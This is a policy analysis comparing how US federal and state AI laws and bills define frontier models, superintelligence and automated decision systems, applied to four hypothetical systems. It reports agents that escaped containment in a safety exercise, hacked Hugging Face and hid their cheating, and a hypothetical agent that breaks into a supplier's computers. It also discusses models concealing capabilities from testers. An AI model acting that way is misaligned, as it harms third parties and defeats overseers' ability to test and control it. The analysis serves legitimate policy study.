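Recent data also raise doubts about the projections. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But in July 2026 the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that model had been released a year earlier. Developers may have done larger runs without publishing the figures, and they may also have spent less on enlarging the initial run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that skepticism about ever-larger initial runs grew after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed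 many in early 2025, but argues that the race isn't over. If developers have moved their spending to reinforcement learning, a definition that counts it, as California's does, will keep up with frontier models better than one that doesn't.

The price of using a model with a given level of performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Cheaper chips can lower this price, so its fall doesn't show that the compute needed for training is falling at the same rate. But companies also cut prices by offering smaller models that match older, larger ones, and those smaller models can fall below the training compute threshold.

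For example, suppose the compute needed to reach a certain level of hacking skill falls by two-thirds each year, and a developer needs 3 × 10^26 operations to reach it in 2026. In 2027 another developer needs only 10^26, and its model isn't covered because the law applies only above that amount. In 2028 a third needs only about 3.3 × 10^25. Unless defenses have improved, the skill is as dangerous as before, but the law doesn't cover the two newer models that have it.

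The two trends are reasons to change the threshold in opposite directions. A state worried about covering too many ordinary models would raise it, while one worried about dangerous small models would lower it. No single threshold can address both concerns, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

### California's annual review

SB 53 deals with this problem by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, but appears not to have published any recommendations yet. The state's tracker of agency reports listed no filing under its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* as of August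 2026.

The law sets criteria for the department's review, and several of them favor compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test would be complex, and developers would struggle to predict whether their models would meet it. Developers can predict training compute in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify it, as the estimate for Claude Opus 4 shows. Revenue is easy to verify if a company publishes its accounts.

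The department's instructions also support a higher threshold. Under the law, "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and if 30 or more models pass 10^26, many of them will be well behind the frontier. A higher threshold would keep the law focused on the leading models. It would also exempt older models whose abilities had not changed, and would still not cover the small models that worried Newsom in 2024.

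An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 analysis, amendments replaced this power with the annual report. The department can therefore only advise, whereas SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the definition itself. Elected legislators still decide who has to obey the law, but this arrangement fits poorly with LawAI's advice that thresholds should be quick and easy to update. Bogen suspects that critics attacked SB 53's threshold less loudly than earlier ones partly because the law promised regular reviews. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps the definition current.

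*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. On November 18, 2026, Newsom's office released separate recommendations for stronger rules, including baseline standards for "all AI companies" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the Legislature took that phrase literally, the standards would apply to AI companies whether or not their models exceed the 10^26 threshold.

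The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A federal definition based on capability could therefore lead California to reconsider its reliance on compute, but the threshold would remain 10^26 until the Legislature passed another bill.

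## Federal definitions based on capability, 2025 and 2026

Congress has not enacted a definition of the most powerful AI models based on what they can do. But since September 2025, members have proposed several, and President Trump has ordered national security officials to set a capability threshold. The consequences attached to these definitions range from a written report to 20 years in prison.

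### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. One of its two definitions of powerful AI, "advanced artificial intelligence system," covers systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Unlike under California's SB 53, the system doesn't have to be a foundation model, so the bill would cover a very large model that designs only proteins.

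Developers of these systems would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that released a system without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill would not require systems to pass the tests. If a developer cooperated, it could release a system that did badly, and the department could only report the results and recommend precautions.

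The second definition, of "artificial superintelligence", depends on capability. An AI must have all three of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

1. It can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
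3. It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The third condition is easy to meet because it requires only that a plausible escape be possible. The second is much harder to meet. The bill uses the term only to tell the department what to study, so if officials misread the definition, they would produce a poor report but no company's duties would change. The department would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and would propose responses, "including potential nationalization".

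Other definitions in the bill are even looser. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which arguably covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Such a broad definition would mostly clutter the data in a research program, but it would be a serious problem in a later bill that copied the phrase and added a penalty.

The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, perhaps one based on capability. The definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is nearly as hard as passing a new bill. The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists no later action. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn has a title on AI systems with the same section headings as S.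 2938, so the testing program may survive in another bill.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the full bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Congress has not passed the bill, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass under Republican control.

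Sanders and Casar's definition shares some wording with the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill but is much easier to meet. The right-hand column follows *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published with their announcement.

| Part of the definition | S. 2938 (2025) | Sanders-Casar summary (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | All three | Either of two |
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds them across "most domains or tasks" | Matches or exceeds them across "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
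| Long autonomous work | Required | Not required |
| Changing its own functions | Required | Not required |
| Danger to humanity | Part of the third condition | Enough by itself, if the AI could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" |
| Legal effect | Officials study it | Nobody may develop or deploy it |

"A broad range" could be well short of "most". The summary's phrase "match or exceed" also sets a lower threshold than usual, since AI that only equaled people would count as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the term generally refers to AI beyond artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning. The bill itself may set a higher threshold than the summary, because Cappelletti describes it as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

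The bill also bans less capable systems. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Reason and Roll Call between them identify five, each of them an ability:

- "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
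- to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- to deceive humans
- to modify its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the news site Common Dreams lists among the bill's prohibitions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any one of these traits, even inside the company that built it.

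### Would the ban cover today's AI?

Reason argues that it would, and its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which stated that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason adds that a company could dispute whether its model "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

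Recent events support the same reading, because an existing system has already engaged in hacking and arguably deception. When Sanders announced the bill, he referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

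Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which applies to advanced development, but the bill would also ban possessing a system that has a precursor trait. A laboratory that stopped all new training on the day the bill became law could still violate that ban if one of its existing models had such a trait.

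The sponsors partly answer this in their summary, which says their new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities" from frontier systems but supervise the destruction of superintelligence. That suggests they expect companies to alter today's models and keep using them. Companies may be able to remove some traits, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens. It is harder to see how they could stop a model from automating AI research without also making it bad at programming.

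Reason's reading of the text is therefore sound, but the sponsors might not consider the result a mistake. They cite the abilities of current models as the reason for the bill, and Sanders told reporters it would be "irresponsible" to let companies make these products more advanced. The better objection is that the bill's title describes a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, while its list of traits covers products already on sale.

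Other critics object to the ban itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement (ITIF, 2026). Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

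In November 2026 Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason found that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so the drafters of the skinny bill would have to write that central definition.

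### Preemption and the FRONTIER Act

Two 2026 House proposals are much closer to California's approach. The first is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released in June. It would impose duties on "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue and bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls it one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to address frontier developers' duties and limits on state regulation together.

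According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), the federal draft's preemption clause would block state laws on the development of "any AI model", whatever its size. If a state required a company with 30 employees to check the training data of a model that reads X-rays, the draft could block that rule even though it would probably impose no duties on the company.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its preemption, which he calls "sweeping" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), would make it do more harm than good. A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, points out that the draft defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that a computer learns from data. A chatbot or a hiring tool is more than its weights, so states could still regulate those products.

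The reply is persuasive about hiring tools, because this draft seems to leave alone laws like New York City's hiring law, which the House's 2025 moratorium would have blocked. The reply is less persuasive about Bullock's safety concern, because state frontier laws deal with the people who train the weights. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that critics consider training the most important part of the process.

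Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. Its sponsors say it would set a uniform national standard and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

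The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model starts from compute and closely follows SB 53's. It counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification", where SB 53 refers to "material modifications". The new phrase is slightly circular, because the bill defines a substantial modification as a change to a frontier model. This matters little, since the bill names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explicitly.

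Heavier duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework and hire an auditor to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

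A developer must meet both tests in a row. Counting spending makes sense because it tracks the scale of the work better than sales do. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would still escape the heavier duties, as it does in California, but only until it had modest sales.

The bill then requires a large developer to assess whether each frontier model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". It defines that as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Help with a weapon doesn't count if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model.

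A Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Yet the bill requires the official to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Algorithmic advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations were very good at hacking power grids, the official could explain the problem in the required review but could not lower the threshold to cover the model.

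### A classified threshold

Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that defines a "covered frontier model" by capability, without first applying a compute test. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Officials must develop classified benchmarks for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and then decide what level of performance makes a model covered, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

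The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA suits a test about hacking because its staff know the subject well. They are less clearly qualified to judge biological risk, which Biden's 2023 order included and this test leaves out.

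The order asked officials to design a voluntary framework by August 1, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier plan allowed 90 days. The order states explicitly that it does not create a mandatory license, although developers may find it hard to refuse, according to a summary on Mondaq.

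Developers can't apply this definition themselves because they can't see the benchmarks. Secrecy is useful because a company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But secrecy would be unacceptable in a law with penalties, because people must be able to find out what the law forbids. The definition is also of little use to California's Department of Technology, which must try to align its recommendations with federal definitions but can't copy a classified one.

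### "Super Intelligence" as a label

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". On September 29 he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

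A statutory definition determines whom a law binds, and a president can't amend it by order. If an agency announces new rules for "Super Intelligence" in hospitals, the rules can apply only to what the underlying statute covers, and a hospital's lawyer would still look up the definition of "artificial intelligence". Similarly, if an agency called a spam filter Super Intelligence, that would not bring it under the Sanders-Casar bill's ban, because a court would apply the bill's own definition.

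A label can cause disputes when a document doesn't define it. Suppose a federal contract forbids a supplier to use "super intelligence" without permission. The supplier could argue that the term has its usual meaning and covers only AI beyond human ability, while the agency could argue that it covers every AI product, as it does in the agency's other documents. A drafter who notices that the term now has two meanings can prevent the dispute by defining it in one sentence.

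### Proving a capability

Each federal text gives the job of judging capability to different people.

| Text | Who judges capability | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department testers | The developer must join the program before release | A report, with no power to block a release |
| Sanders-Casar bill | The new department, and courts in a prosecution | From development onward | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
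| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Before or at release, and regularly for internal use | Risk controls and published reports |
| June 2026 order | The NSA director | Before release, if the developer takes part | Early government access |

Proving that a model has an ability is easier than proving that it lacks one. If a tester gets a model to break into a protected computer, the test has shown that the model can do it. If the model fails, it may be incapable, or the tester may have prompted it poorly. S. 2938 addresses this problem by requiring that tests use attacks at least as strong as those officials expect in the real world. The bill also addresses the possibility that a model might hide "its true capabilities", which could mislead even a skilled tester.

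Like Biden's 2023 order, both superintelligence definitions can cover a model despite its safeguards, because they include AI that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. Testers would therefore have to try modifying the model, but neither definition specifies how much effort counts as easy. An afternoon of fine-tuning probably would, but three months of work by a specialist team probably wouldn't.

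The definitions also don't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or an expert, which could change whether a model meets the standard in fields such as law or medicine. They don't explain how to count "domains" either. A model might surpass most people at chemistry, translation and programming but fail at arranging furniture from a photograph, and a judge would have no rule for deciding whether its abilities covered "a broad range" of domains or "most" of them.

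Applying the phrase "greatly accelerate" requires evidence about what would have happened without AI. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. If the rate rose from 10 points a year to 20, AI would account for more than 5 of the extra 10, and the rate without it would have been below 15. On this simple arithmetic, AI made progress at least a third faster and at most twice as fast. A prosecutor would call either speedup great, but a defense lawyer could dispute both that word and METR's estimate.

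A developer can know a model's compute total in advance, but may discover a banned ability only after building the model and therefore possessing it. This delay matters most when the law is criminal. According to Reason, the Sanders-Casar penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a prosecutor could argue that a company whose last model nearly met the definition was reckless to train a larger one. The bill would reduce this risk for later projects by having companies submit plans to the new department before development, but this would not help a company whose existing model displayed a listed trait on the day the ban began.

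## Which wordings leave general-purpose AI out of scope

Unless Congress enacts a definition based on what a model can do, whether a US law covers a general-purpose model will usually depend on what people use it for or how much compute its developer used to train it.

### Three ways of falling outside

An AI system can fall outside a law because the law's main term doesn't describe it. Under the AI Civil Rights Act, for example, a landlord's homemade points sheet is probably too simple to be a covered algorithm.

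General-purpose AI can also be out of scope because nobody uses it for a covered decision. Under Senator Wyden's bill, scoring software that an employer uses to pick the captain of the company softball team is an automated decision system (ADS), but picking the captain isn't a critical decision.

Finally, the law may not cover the company responsible. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rule on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) applies only to a business that has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A dental practice with $3 million in revenue could have no duties under the rule even if it let software reject its job applicants.

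A drafter has to know which of the three is the problem, because adding "AI agents" to the main term would not help people who apply to that dental practice.

Some definitions include how the software is used, so whether they cover a chatbot depends on what its users do with it. In Colorado's 2026 act, software is "covered ADMT" only when a company uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. A chatbot could therefore qualify when a manager asks it about job applicants, but not when she asks it where to have lunch. The law firm ZwillGen's *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026) describes these laws as generally regulating a system "as it's actually deployed".

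### Four systems and seven texts

Four hypothetical systems show where the wordings differ. The same employer uses the first three. It does business in California and Colorado, and its $80 million in annual revenue meets every size test.

1. A vendor sells a small model that scores résumés. A trained recruiter sees each score, reads the whole résumé and decides whom to interview. She knows what the scores mean and can depart from them.
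2. A manager pastes 120 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whom to interview. He invites the eight people it names and never reads the other résumés. The chatbot's maker doesn't market it for hiring, and its terms of use forbid such decisions.
3. An employee tells an AI agent to find cheaper office supplies. The agent emails suppliers, places an order and breaks into one supplier's computer system to compare prices. It decides nothing about a person.
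4. A developer distills a large model into a small general-purpose one, using 9 × 10^23 operations. The small model is good at finding flaws in software. The developer has released it, but nobody has used it yet.

The chatbot and the agent both run on foundation models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Text | Résumé scorer | Chatbot | Agent | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 ADS definition (never passed) | Covered | Covered | Arguable: it may not make a "decision" that "impacts consumers" | Not until someone uses it in a decision |
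| 2022 ADS definition (never passed, pending again in S. 2164) | Covered | Covered for the employer, arguable for the maker, who may not "reasonably" expect the use | Not covered: no critical decision | Not until someone uses it in a decision |
| AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 (pending) | Covered | Covered for the employer, arguable for the maker, because "reasonably likely" is vague | Arguable: a break-in may be a "consequential action" | Arguable: depends on which uses are "reasonably likely" |
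| Moratorium of 2025 (House passed it, Senate removed it) | Covered | Covered | Covered as an AI system | Covered as an AI model |
| California's ADMT rule (in force, with compliance due by January 1, 2027) | Not covered: a qualified person reviews each case | Covered | Not covered: no significant decision | Not until someone uses it in a decision |
| Colorado's 2026 act (enacted, effective January 1, 2027) | Arguable: the score may not affect the outcome | Arguable: unclear whose intention counts | Not covered: no decision about a person | Not until someone uses it in a decision |
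| California's SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Not covered: too little compute | Model covered, hiring use ignored | Model covered, surrounding software arguable | Not covered: too little compute |

In the moratorium's row, "covered" means that states could not have enforced laws regulating the system. The moratorium is the only text that clearly covers all four systems.

### The manager and the chatbot

The federal definitions of an automated decision system easily cover the manager's use of the chatbot. Under the 2019 wording, software counts if it "facilitates human decision making", and producing a list of eight names does that. Under the 2022 wording, software counts if its result serves as a basis for a decision, as the list does. The AI Civil Rights Act keeps the word "facilitates" and lists employment first among its consequential actions. For the employer, none of the three definitions depends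 on what the chatbot's maker built it to do.

These texts therefore show that laws written for older software can cover general-purpose AI, contrary to a common worry. A definition that covers "any system, software, or process" doesn't need to mention chatbots to include them. According to ZwillGen, the state laws now coming into effect can cover the process around a recommendation or score even when that output isn't the final decision.

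The moratorium's ADS definition required a "simplified output", and its examples included a recommendation, which the manager received. If he had asked for a paragraph on each applicant, that definition might not have applied. The moratorium would still have covered the system, though, because it included AI systems as a separate category.

California's rule, less intuitively, covers the general-purpose chatbot but not the product built for hiring. The recruiter meets all three conditions for human involvement because she understands the score, considers it with the résumé and has authority to decide. The manager also had authority, but he didn't review the information on 112 of the applicants, and he may not have known how the chatbot chose its eight names.

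The positions would reverse if the manager studied every résumé and the recruiter approved scores without looking. ZwillGen warns that if a reviewer never departs from a system's recommendations, this may suggest that the review is only a formality. That pattern would be easier to find in a year of recruitment scores than in one manager's conversation with a chatbot, especially if he used a personal account.

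California's exception for hiring is also harder to use with a chatbot. A business need not let applicants opt out if it uses ADMT solely to assess their ability to do the job and if the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The vendor of a hiring product may have tests to support such a claim, but a manager who typed a question into a chatbot probably has none. As ZwillGen points out, the exception removes only the opt-out, so the employer must still give notice before using the technology, answer requests for information about it and carry out a risk assessment.

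### Colorado's two tests

Colorado's act may cover the recruiter's scores however carefully she reads the résumés. Byte Back notes that the act's definition of "materially influence" doesn't address the human's role, and ZwillGen concludes that even genuine, independent review doesn't necessarily take a system out of scope. The attorney general's rules could still bring human review back into the test.

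In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test. Under the first, a factor is too small to count only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it could count even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor is too small to count if it isn't "a substantial factor", which may be so when independent information played "a significantly larger role".

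Under the second version, it also matters whether the decision-maker understood the subject and had authority to decide after an independent review. These criteria closely resemble California's conditions. The recruiter could meet them, so her employer would have a good argument that the scores were only a minor factor. The law firm Ogletree expected the lower threshold to bring a large share of employment uses within the act, but according to Crenshaw, the October draft adopted the second version.

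That choice brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature dropped when it replaced the 2024 act. The phrase sets a higher threshold in the draft rules than it did in that act, where it meant roughly that an output could have changed the result.

Neither version would help the manager much. The draft presumption covers an output that "constrains an option set", and the chatbot narrowed his options to eight people. His decision matched the output for all 120 applicants. He never opened the résumés, so he can't rebut the presumption by showing that he reviewed them independently.

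The employer's better argument is that the act's natural-language exclusion keeps the chatbot out of the definition of ADMT. The maker's terms of use forbid using it for consequential decisions, as the exclusion requires. The remaining question is whether the "person" who must not intend such a use can be the manager or only the supplier. The August notice listed several unclear points for comment, but not this one.

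The exclusion for tools that only summarize or present information may provide another argument. The manager's chatbot did more than that because it also made recommendations. A closer case would be a chatbot that summarizes a résumé and adds that the applicant "seems unreliable". The draft rules define an "other inference" to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", which suggests that this remark goes beyond summarizing.

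### Who is responsible for the chatbot

A law may cover the manager's use of a chatbot but impose no duties on the chatbot's maker. In the handbook edited by Cavello and colleagues, Eleanor Tursman explains that general-purpose models complicate regulation because more parties can influence how a system performs. In this case, those parties include the company that trained the model, any company that adapted it, the employer and the manager who wrote the question.

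The federal AI Civil Rights Act addresses general-purpose AI more completely than the other texts. It defines developers to include anyone who produces an algorithm "intended or reasonably likely" to be used as a covered algorithm. The maker of a popular chatbot would have difficulty arguing that employers are unlikely to use it for hiring. If a court accepted that argument, the bill would treat the employer as both developer and deployer, so someone would always have the developer's duties.

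The bill would, however, create a lot of work for a chatbot company. A developer has to consider whether "any expected use" of the algorithm could plausibly cause harm, while a deployer considers only its own intended use. A company that sells résumé software has few expected uses to consider. A chatbot company could reasonably expect its product to affect hiring, tenancies, school discipline, insurance claims and bail, and would have to examine each of them. That may be fair for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but the bill sets no minimum company size, so small developers would have the same duty.

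Colorado's draft rules assign some duties to "midstream developers", companies that build one covered product into another. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds and sells an application based on other companies' large language models. The company must obtain the act's required documentation from those models' developers "to the extent possible" and pass it on.

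Such a company might build a résumé scorer on a language model. If the model's maker doesn't know about the scorer, the act doesn't treat the maker as a developer. The maker may then have no documentation to hand over, and the employer would learn about the scorer but little about the model inside it.

Responsibility is also unclear when a third party operates the software. Suppose an employer hires a staffing agency, the agency asks the chatbot for eight names, and the employer interviews those eight without knowing where the list came from. In its August notice, the department asks which company should have the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs the technology, and whether the answer should change if only the agency deals with applicants. The act doesn't address this. The draft defines "deploy" as making use of covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential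 decision, which could describe either the agency or the employer.

Even when responsibility is clear, the duties may be hard to carry out. Colorado's August draft requires the notice to a rejected applicant to state the "principal reason(s)" for the outcome specifically. If the manager asks the chatbot why it left someone out, its answer may not describe what determined the list. If he asks for the list again, he may get different names. ZwillGen notes that when outputs are hard to reproduce, it is also harder to document how they influenced a decision, but it adds that US laws generally don't require a perfect technical explanation. An employer can at least keep a record of the question, the list and the model version.

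### An agent that breaks in

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise. The harm came from what the agents did, not from a judgment about a person, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan.

ADS definitions fit such cases badly because they classify software by its role in a decision. If "decision" means a mental process, an agent acting alone might never make one, so the 2019 definition would apply only if the agent helped a person decide. The definition could then cover a tool that gives advice more easily than an unsupervised agent. If "decision" means a choice with consequences, the agent made several, including the choice to break in. If the break-in exposed customers' records, it would also have affected consumers.

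The 2022 definition has the same ambiguity, although Cavello points to examples in a press release for the bill that suggest its sponsors meant to cover systems that carry out actions. Even so, the bill would impose no duties on a company whose agent hacks a supplier, because the hacking isn't a critical decision about anyone's access to a job, a home or another listed service.

California's rule shows most clearly that a system can meet the legal definition and still fall outside the main duties because of how it is used. The agent that chooses a stationery supplier handles the names and email addresses of suppliers' staff and acts "without human involvement", so it arguably fits the definition of automated decisionmaking technology better than the résumé scorer does. The rule's main duties don't apply to the agent because choosing a stationery supplier isn't a significant decision.

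The break-in may have been a consequential action under the AI Civil Rights Act, which regulates such actions as well as decisions. The Act defines a consequential action as "an act" likely to have a material effect on certain things, including "security and authentication" relating to banking, utilities or a "public accommodation". The last term covers any business that offers goods or services to the general public, even without a physical location, and Hugging Face offers online services to the public. However, the drafters probably had identity checks in mind when they wrote "security and authentication".

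It is also unclear whether OpenAI would count as a deployer, since a deployer must use the algorithm for a commercial act. A safety exercise earns no money directly, but the bill includes activities "in furtherance of" being paid, and a company tests a product partly so that it can sell it.

Covering the agents would achieve little, however. The bill's evaluations are for "harm", which it limits to adverse effects that are based on a protected characteristic such as race, involve force or similar treatment, or infringe a constitutional right. Stealing a company's data would not normally be any of these. A developer could foresee the break-in and still record a finding of no plausible harm and send it to the Federal Trade Commission.

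SB 53 applies because the agent's model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so its developer has duties whatever the agent does. A large developer must also publish a risk framework, which might well lead it to test for hacking. But one break-in may be far from catastrophic, and the employer that sent the agent shopping has no duties under the law. The law may also not cover the software that gives the model its browser and email account.

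### When an agent does affect a person

The results change if the employer tells the same agent to fill a vacancy. The agent advertises the job, screens applicants, books interviews and emails rejections, and nobody checks its work. California's rule plainly covers the screening. So does Colorado's act, which defines a consequential decision as "a decision, determination, or action" about a consumer. Because the definition includes "action", it can cover the screening whether or not an agent is capable of making a decision.

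But the Colorado General Assembly excluded routine scheduling and the "communication of decisions" from consequential decisions, as long as they don't materially influence who gets the job. The act therefore probably doesn't cover the interview bookings and rejection emails, but it does cover the screening. An employer would have to divide the agent's work into steps and decide which ones have that influence.

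The division is hard to apply when an agent prepares a decision that simpler software makes. ZwillGen notes that language models, including agents, are taking on intermediate steps in processes where older models or fixed rules still make the final decision. Suppose an agent calls former employers and records each reference as good or bad, and a fixed rule then rejects anyone with two bad references. The agent doesn't make the final decision, but an applicant can be rejected because it recorded a lukewarm reference as bad.

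Colorado's wording can cover that agent, because the act gives classifying as an example of how an output affects an outcome. The draft presumption also applies when an agent chooses which documents a person sees, because it covers outputs "used to screen data made available to the decision-maker". Without such wording, a company could argue that the person based the decision on the documents and not on the agent's work.

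### A small model that nobody has used

The distilled model falls outside most ADS texts until someone uses it in a covered decision, such as a landlord's choice of tenants. Its training compute then makes no difference, and an ADS law treats a 30-billion-parameter model the same as a much larger one if both produce the same shortlist. For decisions about people, use-based wording therefore avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds.

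A definition based on decisions such as employment and housing doesn't address the danger that a criminal might use a general-purpose model to find and exploit flaws in a hospital's software, because the criminal's choice of victim isn't one of those decisions. SB 53 addresses dangers of this sort, but it doesn't apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The AI Civil Rights Act might give the model's developer duties before anyone used it, since a developer must evaluate a covered algorithm before offering it for a consequential action. The duty applies only if the model is "reasonably likely" to be used for such an action. A general model that can rank résumés probably meets that test, but a version that only finds software flaws probably doesn't, unless a court accepted the broad reading of "security". Even then, the evaluation would leave out most hacking because the bill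 defines harm narrowly.

### Whether the omissions are deliberate

Some of these omissions are clearly choices. Winters thinks the 2019 bill had "a better focus" because its drafters wrote it before generative AI reached the mass market. He worries that legislators now pay less attention to harms that are already happening and more to speculative ones. On that view, a law about unfair hiring and lending has no reason to cover a shopping agent that gets out of control.

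Colorado's drafting history also suggests that the law's wording was deliberate. The framework that the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) proposed already excluded technology that communicates in natural language. Davis Polk describes the group as including industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, think the legislature left the term "AI" out of the main definition so that critics would not label the result an AI law.

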